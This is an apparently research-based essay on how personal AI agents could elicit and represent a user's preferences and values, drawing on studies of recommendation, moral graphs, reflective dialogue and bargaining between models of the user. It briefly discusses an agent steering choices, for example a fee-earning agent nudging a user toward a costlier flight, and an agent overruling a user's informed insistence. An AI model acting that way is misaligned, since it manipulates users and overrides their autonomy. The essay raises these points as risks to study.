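| Experience | Examples to react to | The style of the room |
| Credence | An explanation | The terms for cancelling |

In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, nobody could state a preference about all ten features from questions alone. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Almost every feature was easy for some people and hard for others, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining. However, the study counted any stated preference as a success and didn't test whether people still held it later.

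The researchers then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues: clothes, films and books. Each user's target was an item that a real person had bought or rated highly. The agent had up to five turns of conversation, then searched the catalogue and wrote a report recommending five items. It succeeded only if the user picked the target from the report, so the target had to be among the five and the user had to have learned enough to recognize it.

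The highest result in any catalogue was 56%, by GPT-5.2 for clothes. The best results for films and books were 46% and 20%. Most of the difficulty was in learning the user's preferences rather than in searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

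Saracay and colleagues found that the agents asked plenty of questions, typically six to ten per conversation, but that no model explained technical features unprompted. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what users had already said. The agents did show examples, but often described them only by features the user already knew about. Some descriptions also left out or misstated features, so users passed over the right item. When the researchers replaced the descriptions in GPT-4.1-mini's conversations with complete ones, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. The two models tested with access to the user's past ratings both scored lower with it in all three catalogues.

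These models are several generations old, and newer ones may explain more. The test is also strict, since a real shopper might be just as happy with another of the 37,570 items in the clothes catalogue. In other ways, CoPref users are easier to help than real people. They form a preference after a single suitable example or explanation and never change it. More importantly, the target determines in advance what they will prefer, so although they learn which features matter, the agent can't influence what they conclude about them. In Slovic's experiments, how a question was asked did influence people's conclusions.

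### How an explanation can steer

Suppose Ruth is choosing between her three flights to Chicago. If her agent explains how a short night affects concentration, she may pick the $370 flight that gives her eight hours of sleep. If it mentions how many evenings with her children she has missed this month, she may pick the 6:00 a.m. flight. Both explanations could be accurate and useful. But the agent can't explain everything, and what it explains first may determine which flight she takes.

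Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied software that generates small apps, such as planners and study guides, and marks the parts that users might want to change. Twelve people tried it. Of the 169 preferences they rated, they said 63% had emerged when they saw a mark, while the rest were already on their minds. One participant would probably have been satisfied with the original app if they hadn't seen the alternatives. The marks may have helped people notice what they already cared about, or they may have given them new preferences, and the ratings can't separate the two.

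A polished option can also make alternatives harder to imagine. In a preliminary study with ten people, participants struggled to imagine changes to a polished design. One said of a finished app that "having already seen it, my thinking converged on it". In the main study, rough sketches made people feel freer to change things. Participants also welcomed suggestions they ignored about as much as those they acted on, partly because seeing an alternative confirmed that they preferred what they had. Ruth's agent might therefore do better to show her two or three rough plans than one finished itinerary to approve.

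The agent can't avoid the problem by saying nothing, because Ruth will then tend to accept whatever it proposes. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the same difficulty for doctors who ask patients to choose a treatment. As Slovic reports, MacLean thought that doctors help construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating the patients, but he had no simple guidelines for this. An agent's developer may also profit from a particular answer, as Meta would if Muse persuaded a user to make a purchase that carried a fee.

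Some precautions take little effort. The agent can give the best reason for each option before asking Ruth to choose. For an expensive decision, it can ask her both which option she prefers and how much she would pay for each, and tell her if her answers conflict. A longer conversation would give her more time to reflect, though few people would want one about a hotel. The agent should also record that she formed the preference while talking to it, and what it had told her by then. Otherwise it may later treat her answer as a long-standing wish, even though its own explanations have been changing what she wants.

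## Storing values together with their reasons

An agent that stores what its user prefers, but not why, can't tell when the reason for a preference no longer applies. Some philosophers and computer scientists think an agent should mainly store what a person values and why, and treat preferences as conclusions it can work out again when circumstances change.

### Four assumptions about preferences

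Zhi-Xuan and colleagues oppose a view they call "preferentism", which they describe as a cluster of four theses. A researcher can hold some of these theses without the others.

- People act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
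- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

A personal agent depends most on the third. The main argument against it is that people construct preferences from reasons, so preferences are not basic. A preference records only that one option is better than another. Philosophers call "better" a thin concept, in contrast to thick ones such as beauty, humour or health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. If Ruth calls an evening with her children "unhurried", she is praising it and saying what it was like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an agent without this kind of information is unlikely to extend her preferences to new options in ways she would endorse.

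Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a human decision in three stages. When Ruth chooses a flight to Chicago, she first evaluates each option separately for cost, rest and family time. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she is willing to, which may leave some flights unranked. Finally, she picks a flight. Since choices alone may reveal too little about her values, the researchers would also use what language models have learned about the meaning of words like "helpful".

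Preferentism is common in AI research, though often by default. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. The review builds on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique, so it isn't an independent test of that critique.

The critique also matters less for some tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate in narrow settings where people readily trade off their values, such as travel planning. Ruth can usually say whether an hour of comfort is worth $50. A single score becomes harder to rely on when the same agent also answers her email, arranges her evenings and helps her decide whether to change jobs.

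### A request Ruth will regret

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant with such a wide role should instead follow the norms of a good assistant, using what it learns about Ruth's preferences as information. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what she wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It understands her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people.

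They point out that developers already do something like this. When companies pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the rater personally enjoys more, so the ratings are evidence about the standard a chatbot should meet in its role.

Now suppose Ruth quarrels with her sister on the phone. At 11 p.m. she tells her agent to cancel the family's $1,100 tickets for her sister's birthday weekend and to write that they aren't coming. The agent has good reason to think she will regret this by breakfast. The rule "satisfy her preferences" doesn't settle what the agent should do, because tonight she prefers to cancel and tomorrow she will probably prefer to go.

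If the airline gives full refunds until noon the next day, the norms work well. The agent can tell her about the deadline, offer to wait until morning, and cancel at once if she still wants it to. But if the refund ends at midnight, waiting could cost her $1,100. Her love for her sister is a reason to keep the tickets, and respect for her autonomy is a reason to cancel them. The norms allow values to take priority over a request but don't specify when they should. If she repeats the instruction after hearing the likely consequences, the agent should probably cancel, since the money and the family are hers. It could still suggest waiting until morning to send the message to her sister, because that has no deadline.

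A preferentist could get much the same behaviour by having the agent satisfy Ruth's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. But an agent confident enough in its prediction of those preferences could overrule her even after she had heard the warning and insisted. Under the assistant's norms, the agent would at least have to count her insistence as a reason in itself.

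Someone also has to decide on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive list and that everyone affected should negotiate one. *Position* (2026) agrees with them in rejecting preferentism but objects that people with harmful values may negotiate norms that endorse those values. It proposes starting with a non-negotiable minimum standard.

### What rankings and plain text leave out

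*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025) extended the argument to institutions such as companies and markets. It proposed "thick models of value", which are structured representations that record what a value is about, what justifies it and how it relates to other values.

They have three objections to preference orderings. First, an ordering can reflect anything that affects behaviour, including addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts work before relationships out of ambition has the same ordering as someone who does so because everyone at the office does. Economists have tried to exclude distorted choices, but deciding which are distorted requires a view about what is good for people, which the ordering doesn't supply. Second, an ordering doesn't include reasons, such as caring about health in order to be there for one's children. Third, it represents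 social practices as private tastes. It can record that people at the end of a concert prefer clapping to not clapping, but not that they clap because that is how an audience shows appreciation.

Written values avoid some of these problems, since a sentence can include a reason. Ruth might put "Family comes first" in the text file her agent reads. But Edelman and colleagues argue that unstructured text doesn't settle how to apply a value in a new case. In their example, an AI system must "be helpful," and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could be helpful in some sense by supplying the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas without giving answers. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may have unforeseen effects in other cases.

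Edelman and colleagues argue that asking the user what she meant only postpones the problem, because an agent with no account of what a value is can't tell when it has an adequate answer. A text description of a user's values can also include things that aren't values, such as political slogans, or phrases that the model suggested and the user merely accepted. After a few months, Ruth may not know which lines in her file began as her own ideas.

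These claims rest on argument rather than measurement. Most current models would probably explain the ideas to the student without being told to. The contrast with text is also less sharp than it sounds. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism of text because it comes with precedents and procedures for interpretation. They object to text that has no such structure.

### Four tests for a value

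They group the ways of adding structure under four headings. Each way restricts what can count as a value without determining which values Ruth should have, much as grammar restricts how people form sentences without determining what they say. The table gives examples for Ruth.

| Requirement | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The value has the right subject or form. | Giving the children her full attention, which is part of living well for her | Landing before 6 p.m., which is only a means to that |
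| It is tied to real practices or situations. | A reason she gave for turning down a promotion | A phrase she ticked in a set-up menu |
| It passes a basic test of fitness. | Honesty, which tends to be useful to different people in many situations | Wanting the window seat on one scenic flight |
| A change in it is an improvement. | She moves from "home every evening" to "home when they need me", and thinks the second is what she cared about all along. | She stops minding late flights because her agent keeps booking them. |

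The third requirement draws on the philosopher J. David Velleman, who suggests that values are patterns of goodness that hold up from many points of view. The fourth draws on Charles Taylor's idea that a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission, and on Ruth Chang's idea that a more comprehensive value can explain how to balance two others. For example, respect for the person you are talking to could explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

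The fourth requirement matters most for an agent that can influence its user, because it lets the agent question a change instead of just recording it. It is also the hardest to apply. For example, Ruth might sincerely say that she now tolerates late flights because she has learned to relax.

### Interviewing 500 Americans

Edelman and colleagues' main example of a working method is moral graph elicitation, which three of them had developed earlier in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). The three designed it to combine the values of many people, but most of its steps concern one person at a time.

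1. The participant chooses one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and says what the chatbot should consider when it answers.
2. An interviewer running on GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule is there to protect. If the participant is stuck, it asks for a story from their own life, or about somebody they admire.
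3. The interviewer removes criteria that are only means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects a value.
4. A language model writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to. The participant edits it until satisfied.
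5. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's in a particular context. Other participants judge whether the person in the story became wiser.
6. If a majority agrees, the software adds an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

Here, value A is "wiser" than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A makes clear what was important about B or balances B with other concerns. In the study, participants found it wiser to help people put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

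The 500 participants were representative of the US in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. The interviews produced a card for 97% of them. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 85 values connected by 100 arrows, with only one small loop. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. The researchers also ran two exercises in which similar samples wrote and voted on short comments, and the interviews got better ratings than these exercises on every question the researchers compared.

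There was also some evidence that the values carried over to new cases. Participants saw a mixture of cards and chose those that would be wise for their own request. They selected 38.2% of the cards written for that request and 38.3% of those written for the other two requests.

The approval figures are less impressive than they look, because people who have edited a card until they like it will tend to say that it represents them. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a convincing story might sway people. Showing some participants the same two values with the story reversed would help test this. Most importantly, the study didn't train a model on the graph, so it doesn't show that an AI system would act better with such a graph.

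### A card for "time with family"

An agent could give the same interview to Ruth alone, so that the arrows come from her own judgements rather than a majority's. Her record might look like this, with the last two rows added to include the reasons Edelman and colleagues demand and to show who supplied the words.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Being there at the end of the day |
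| What she attends to | Whether the children can have her full attention, and whether there is time for them to bring up something that is bothering them |
| Context | School nights when the children are at home |
| Wiser than | "Home by six", when she is deciding on work commitments |
| Reason | They tell her things at bedtime that they never mention on the phone. |
| Source | Interview in October, in which she replaced the agent's phrase "quality time" with "full attention" |

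Now a client emails to ask if their monthly call can move from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. so that a colleague in Singapore can join. Ruth's rules cover flights and spending, but not calls. She would take the call at home, so "home by six" gives no reason to refuse, and a score that counted her hours at home would not change. But the children go to bed at eight, and the call would take the hour she cares about most. With this record, the agent could suggest 8:30 p.m. instead, after telling Ruth why. If the children were at their grandparents' that week, it could accept 7 p.m.

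This card doesn't show how much the client matters to Ruth, and she might well take the call at seven if the client were about to leave for a competitor. But she could at least see which consideration the agent had relied on and correct it. That would be harder if the agent had only a low score for evening calls.

### Who decides what counts as a value

Anyone who designs a format for values must decide what to leave out. Edelman and colleagues cite "acquiring wealth" as merely instrumental, but for someone who grew up poor, having money in the bank may be part of living well. The interview can also leave out something that matters to the person. Some participants began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended with cards about consulting trusted mentors and the girl's own relationship with her faith. A believer might feel that the interviewer had replaced obedience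 to God with something more acceptable to a secular reader.

Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that people approved the final wording, and that those whose first messages were more ideological felt just as well represented as the rest. Edelman and colleagues add that no method is neutral, because an agent could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, and choosing a few already requires some idea of what people care about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, the agent needs to know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind is a good test.

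This shows that every designer has to make assumptions, but not that these are the right ones. A personal agent can reduce the damage by keeping Ruth's original words next to the card. It also needs somewhere to store what the interview discards, because Ruth still wants an aisle seat even if that preference doesn't express any value.

### Reasons as inputs to a utility function

A defender of utility functions could say that the record only adds better inputs. The agent could include "full attention at bedtime" in its weighted total, alongside cost and sleep.

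Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two replies. The first is that a single total works only if Ruth can always trade her values off against each other, and it doesn't record why she accepts a particular trade. Keeping several scores, as some methods for incomplete preferences do, would remove that requirement but still wouldn't record her reasons. The second reply is that many values aren't simple features an agent can read off an option. To judge whether an action is helpful, an agent has to estimate what the other person is trying to do, then whether the action got them closer to it. Similarly, an airline's database has no column for whether a flight leaves time for a proper bedtime.

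But a language model can often make such judgements and pass the results to a utility function as numbers. The two approaches could then make the same choice for one evening, but they differ when a reason stops applying. Suppose Ruth's children become teenagers who stay up later than she does. A weight on bedtimes would remain until enough new choices had reduced it, while an agent that had stored her reason could immediately ask her whether it still applied. A designer could add the children's ages as another input, but would first have to realise that they matter.

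### Whether a capable model needs the structure

If a language model can work out what "full attention" means, it may also be able to work out a value's context and priority from an ordinary paragraph. Klingefjord and colleagues considered leaving these details to the model and wrote, "This could work!", but they had reservations. Nobody could inspect the values the model was really using, and it might fall back on average values or on biases in its training data. Ruth's agent, for example, might fill the gaps in her file with what a typical working mother would want.

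Plain text can hold a lot of information about a person's values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used language models to write plain-text summaries of people's values from examples of their ratings. The summaries kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples and contained more information than demographic details did. The paper left for later work the question of how models handle conflicting values within one summary. Structure should help most with such conflicts.

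Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They used a standard questionnaire to measure how important 19 broad values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for others, were to 959 Americans, and picked 152 of them with very different profiles. They then had language models give advice on invented dilemmas in which values conflict.

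One version of the prompt described all 19 of a person's values in words. Another included only those that mattered for the dilemma. To choose them, a language model rated each value's relevance r as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the software multiplied this by u, the value's importance to the person compared with their own average:

s = u × r

Suppose Ruth's u is 1.2 for caring, 0.5 for achievement and 0.9 for pleasure. If the relevance ratings for the evening call are 1, 1 and 0, the values score 1.2, 0.5 and 0. The prompt would name the top two, caring and achievement, and leave out pleasure, even though she generally cares more about pleasure than achievement. It would also name up to two relevant values that she cares about less than average, so that the model could give them less weight.

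The table shows how closely the order of the relevant values in the advice matched their order in the person's profile, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 0.214 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 0.354 |

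Selecting values clearly helped. But both prompts were plain text drawn from the same questionnaire, and neither gave the person's reasons, so the result supports storing values in a form an agent can search, not thick models as a whole. The scoring also favored the selected prompt, because it counted only values that the same relevance ratings had picked out. The 51 people who rated the advice saw only a small effect. They found the selected values 0.19 points more visible on a six-point scale than in advice written without any information about the person.

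The models' advice also matched profiles least well for people who cared most about power, achievement or wealth, perhaps because training had made the models cautious and considerate by default. A well-organized record of such a person's values is of limited use if the model keeps reverting to those defaults.

Structure alone also did little in Shah's planning tests, where separate records worked no better than a merged profile when both had the same arbitration instruction. For Ruth, the most useful comparison would be to store one interview both as a card with reasons and as an ordinary paragraph, give each version to the same agent, and let her judge how the agent handles cases that neither version mentions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. Both models in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's table are small and now old, and a stronger model may need less help with an ordinary paragraph.

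Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations". They describe an agent that would look after its user's values, for example by finding out that someone who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment more than the longest possible life. One of their open questions is how to tell whether such an agent is helping a person think or subtly manipulating them.

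A detailed record of Ruth's reasons would make it easier to manipulate her. An agent that earns a fee on bookings could describe the more expensive flight as the one that gets her home for bedtime, and that description might be true. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matching a person's values is likely to persuade them more, whoever it benefits. They don't think a change to the method can remove this risk, and suggest safeguards such as telling users when an agent has tailored something to their values.

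## Deciding by deliberation and by several models of the user

Ruth's agent can use a record of her reasons to understand why she wants to be home at bedtime, but not to determine whether bedtime matters more than keeping a client who is about to leave. The agent could settle this in advance with fixed weights or a fixed order of priorities, but Ruth may be unable to provide either. It could instead wait until a conflict arises, then talk it through with her, reason about it alone, or have separate models of her concerns vote or bargain.

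### A transcript as the user model

An agent can get a missing detail by asking a short clarifying question. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) designed a longer conversation in which a person works out what they mean by a value such as respect. A language model then uses the transcript to judge new cases.

1. Software groups examples of an AI agent's behaviour by similarity and picks a typical one from each group. The person says whether each is respectful, and why.
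2. A language model reads these explanations, guesses which features the person is relying on, and suggests others. The person explains why each one does or doesn't matter.
3. If this changes the person's mind, they go back and revise their first answers.
4. The model estimates how likely the person is to call each of some new examples respectful. It asks about the one closest to 50%, where it is least certain, and adds the answer to the transcript.
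5. To judge a new case, the model reads the whole transcript with a description of the case and picks the likelier label.

Ruth could do this for "work shouldn't crowd out my family". Her agent might show her four past weeks from her calendar, guess that she is counting the evenings she was away, and ask whether answering email during dinner also matters.

Blair and colleagues tested the system, which ran on GPT-3.5, in two studies. In the first, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully while picking apples near other characters' orchards. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The table shows how often each method matched a person's own judgement of new cases. The farming scores are adjusted so that guessing would get 50%.

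| Method | Farming game | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| The same network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Dialogue helped in both studies, though the second had only nine participants and its result is borderline (p = 0.05). Dialogue was most useful where people disagreed. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set, so pooling their labels did not help. They agreed more about the car, where 30 plain labels outperformed the dialogue by 14 percentage points.

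Labelling was also quicker than the dialogues, which took 16 and 18 minutes on average. At the speed participants worked, 30 labels would take about eight minutes for the farming game and seven for the car. But participants labelled the cases after the dialogue, which may have made them faster and more consistent.

That order creates a bigger problem because the test compares the system with judgements that the dialogue may have shaped. Seven of the 21 people in the farming study revised their earlier answers, and some adopted features that the system had suggested. Blair and colleagues see this as reflection working as intended. But participants may simply have accepted plausible suggestions, and a higher accuracy score would not show which happened.

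### Questions before a big decision

Two studies from 2026 tested agents that held reflective conversations with people facing real decisions, such as whether to change jobs, move or have a child. The agents asked questions and gave no advice.

Suppose Ruth is considering a job in Chicago. She writes five thoughts about salary and housing and one about how she would feel. The agent in *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) sorts such thoughts into three categories: feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It counts the thoughts and supporting details in each. At every turn, it asks the person either about the least explored category or to develop an existing thought. It would probably ask Ruth about past moves or about her feelings.

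The researchers assigned 64 people to this agent and 64 to a baseline that ran on the same language model. The baseline had instructions to broaden and deepen the person's thinking, but it kept no such counts. Of the adaptive agent's users, 72% agreed that its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the baseline. The two agents did about equally well at getting people to elaborate.

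The baseline moved people toward analytic language whether they had started out emotional, intuitive or reserved. This is worrying for personal agents, because an ordinary language model with sensible instructions made different people reason more alike. The adaptive agent mostly left each group's dominant style in place. However, the researchers formed the groups from people's starting scores, and extreme scores tend to move toward the average anyway. They also measured style by counting words, and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. Ten participants complained that the agent only asked questions or said they had expected advice.

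The adaptive agent assumes that a neglected category needs attention. In *Why This and Not That* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026), the agent checked this assumption whenever it was about to change the subject. It told the person what pattern it saw, asked why they thought the pattern was there, and let them choose what to discuss next. Across 232 such moments, the 62 participants chose the agent's planned direction 45.3% of the time.

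People's explanations fell into nine categories. The most common, at 27.6%, was a deliberate judgement about what mattered most. Others cited a personal tendency, an emotion such as guilt, or the nature of the decision. In one set of 19 moments that looked nearly identical to the agent, people gave eight of the nine kinds of explanation. If Ruth says little about her feelings, she may be avoiding them, or she may have dealt with them last month.

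When people continued the conversation, they still moved away from the dominant category 74.4% of the time. Telling Ruth "you've mostly talked about money" and letting her choose may therefore do much to broaden her thinking without steering her. But the study had no comparison group, and Tarvirdians and colleagues warn that people's explanations may be after-the-fact rationalizations.

### When explaining a preference makes it worse

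Timothy Wilson, a psychologist who co-wrote the classic 1977 paper on such rationalizations, later tested whether producing them does harm. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. Their ratings barely matched the experts' (average correlation 0.11), while the other students' ratings matched fairly well (0.55). In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons when choosing university courses were less likely to pick those that earlier students had rated highly.

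Wilson and Schooler argue that this happens because people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be why they like something, and then adjust their preferences to fit those reasons. A reflective dialogue could easily have this effect on Ruth. If asked why she likes a hotel, she may mention the gym because it is easy to name, and her agent may then book hotels with gyms she never uses.

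Disagreeing with jam experts isn't necessarily a mistake, since a student may like a different jam. A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoids this objection. Students who explained their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later than those who hadn't.

The effect has limits. In 1989, Wilson and colleagues found that explaining an attitude tends to change it when people know little about the subject, but much less when they know a lot. In 2000, McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons worsened people's judgements of advertisements but improved their answers on a more analytical task. In support of reflection, Blair and colleagues also cite consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable, though a stable preference can still be a bad one.

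Ruth's agent should therefore probably discuss reasons with her when a choice depends on facts and consequences, as with the job in Chicago. For the look of a hotel room, it would do better to show her photographs and note her reaction. It could also ask her a few weeks later whether she is still happy with a choice, which none of the dialogue studies did.

The user's time is the other constraint. If the agent can use the transcript of a 16-minute dialogue for 100 later decisions, she spends about ten seconds per decision, provided her views don't change in the meantime. But each dialogue in Blair and colleagues' studies covered a single value, and ten values would take more than two and a half hours. Long conversations make sense for rare decisions with large consequences, and for a few values that affect many small decisions.

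### Spending more thought on harder cases

An agent can also deliberate by itself. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, a family of moral theories that base right action on what the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. Getting everyone together for every decision is impossible, so they propose cheaper approximations. An agent can simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everybody acted in the same way, or follow an existing rule, which they treat as the stored result of an earlier agreement. "Resource-rational" means that the agent chooses among these methods by weighing their accuracy against their cost. It picks the method m with the highest expected value of

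∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

Here xₘ is the decision the method leads to, and Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it compared with having no agreement. The symbol ∏ means the agent multiplies everyone's gains together. C is how much computing, time or questions the method requires.

Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person whom the rule protects. For example, an agent might need to open a colleague's protected file when nobody can reach the colleague. In the 120 easy cases, only the rule-breaker would gain, and only slightly.

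Models that followed rules used little text and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation answered almost perfectly in both but used the most text. When prompted to choose a method first, based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, models mostly followed rules in easy cases and simulated a negotiation more often in hard ones. Their accuracy and text use fell in between. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and defined them as the outcome of an ideal negotiation, so the near-perfect scores show that models can carry out the method, but not that its answers are right.

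An agent that serves one person can also easily match its effort to the difficulty of a decision. Ruth's agent can apply her 8 p.m. rule without further thought on an ordinary trip, and think harder when her sister is in hospital. Since the rule protects Ruth herself, the agent can often ask her to waive it instead of simulating her consent.

The idea of agreement carries over less well to conflicts within one person. Contractualism protects people from having others' wishes imposed on them. If Ruth misses a dinner with friends to finish a report, she both bears the loss and gets the benefit, so the choice isn't unfair to her "social side". Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) similarly point out in *Intuitions of Compromise* that the mathematics of combining preferences is the same for a group and for conflicts within one person, but the assumptions may differ. But if Ruth's husband has to cancel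 his own plans because she is away, he has a claim of his own, which her agent shouldn't treat as just another of her preferences. Levine and colleagues think that a personal agent should be "reasonably steerable", following its user within limits that protect other people.

### A work voice and a family voice

Bargaining may still be a useful way to find a compromise, even if fairness isn't the reason for using it. Suppose a client invites Ruth to a two-day workshop in Chicago, and her daughter is in a school play on the second evening. Her agent keeps two models of her, one for work and one for family, and each scores three plans. In plan A she stays for the whole workshop, in plan B she attends the first day and flies home, and in plan C she joins by video.

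| Plan | Work | Family | Sum | Product | Sum, family scores doubled | Product, family scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both days | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 32 |
| B: first day only | 5 | 6 | 11 | 30 | 17 | 60 |
| C: by video | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 20 | 36 |

The Nash bargaining solution picks the plan with the highest product, which is B. B and C have equal sums, but C has a lower product because a low score for either voice pulls the whole product down.

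Suppose the family voice had used a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10. Ruth's preferences would be the same, but C would now have the highest sum. B would still have the highest product, because doubling one voice's scores doubles every product and leaves their order the same. This is an advantage for a personal agent, which may have learned the two sets of scores from different data and have no common unit for them. Levine and colleagues' formula loses this advantage because it subtracts a cost from the product. If following a rule would lead to C and further thought would lead to B, thinking adds 12 to the product on the first scale and 24 on the second, so it would be worth a cost of 15 only on the second scale.

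Bargaining doesn't remove the need for weights either. Treating work and family equally is itself a weighting. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a version of bargaining that raises each voice's gain to the power of its share of influence. In Ruth's case, this version chooses B whenever work's share is between about 31% and 70%. A weighted sum on the original scales chooses B only between 50% and 57%. The agent still needs to estimate how much each concern counts, but the estimate can be much less exact than a weighted sum requires.

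The product also depends on the zero point, which is what each voice gets if they fail to agree. Two people negotiating know what happens if they don't reach a deal, but it isn't obvious what failing to agree would mean for Ruth's concerns. An agent's designer could change Ruth's plans just by choosing a different fallback. If the fallback is the lowest score each voice gives any of the three plans, B still wins. If the fallback is to decline the invitation, which is worth 0 to work and 9 to family, A and B would leave the family voice worse off than no agreement, so only C is acceptable.

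People seem to find the product's compromises appealing. Moore and colleagues showed Americans three proposals that would help three equal groups by different amounts, such as by cutting the cost of a medical visit, and asked which was the best compromise. Where the sum and the product disagreed, 54% chose the product's proposal and 17% chose the sum's. With charts, between 67% and 76% chose the product's. But the participants were dividing benefits between groups, where fairness matters, and might answer differently about their own work and family. The choice of method may also matter less often than the example suggests. In a large dataset of values for and against everyday actions, the sum and the product disagreed in about 1.5% of cases (1,521 of 98,694).

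### Delegates who trade votes

A moral parliament allows more negotiation than a formula does. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed it further. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates make deals, then vote.

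Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore have the imaginary delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group could win such a lottery, so the majority has a reason to offer it something. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which avoids acting on an unpopular option by bad luck.

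In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Forty delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pork pie. Thirty care about vertebrates and favour linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and favour lentil curry. Twenty object only to pork. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes. They estimated how the bargaining would go rather than calculating it.

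Ruth is sure that both family and work matter, so for her a 60/40 split would have to stand for how much each matters, not the chance that each is the one that matters. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a related approach in which each voice gets a share of the person's resources. This may suit Ruth better, because her agent could give the voice for work a certain number of evenings a month and let it trade them.

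Trading works only if the agent considers several decisions together. Suppose Ruth has an important client presentation on Tuesday that clashes with an ordinary family dinner, and drinks with colleagues on Friday that clash with her daughter's birthday. If equally strong voices for work and family bargain over each day separately, with the worse outcome for each as the fallback, the Nash solution is to toss a coin each time. Ruth then has a one-in-four chance of missing both the presentation and the birthday. If they bargain over the whole week, work gives up the drinks in return for family giving up the dinner, and Ruth attends both the presentation and the birthday.

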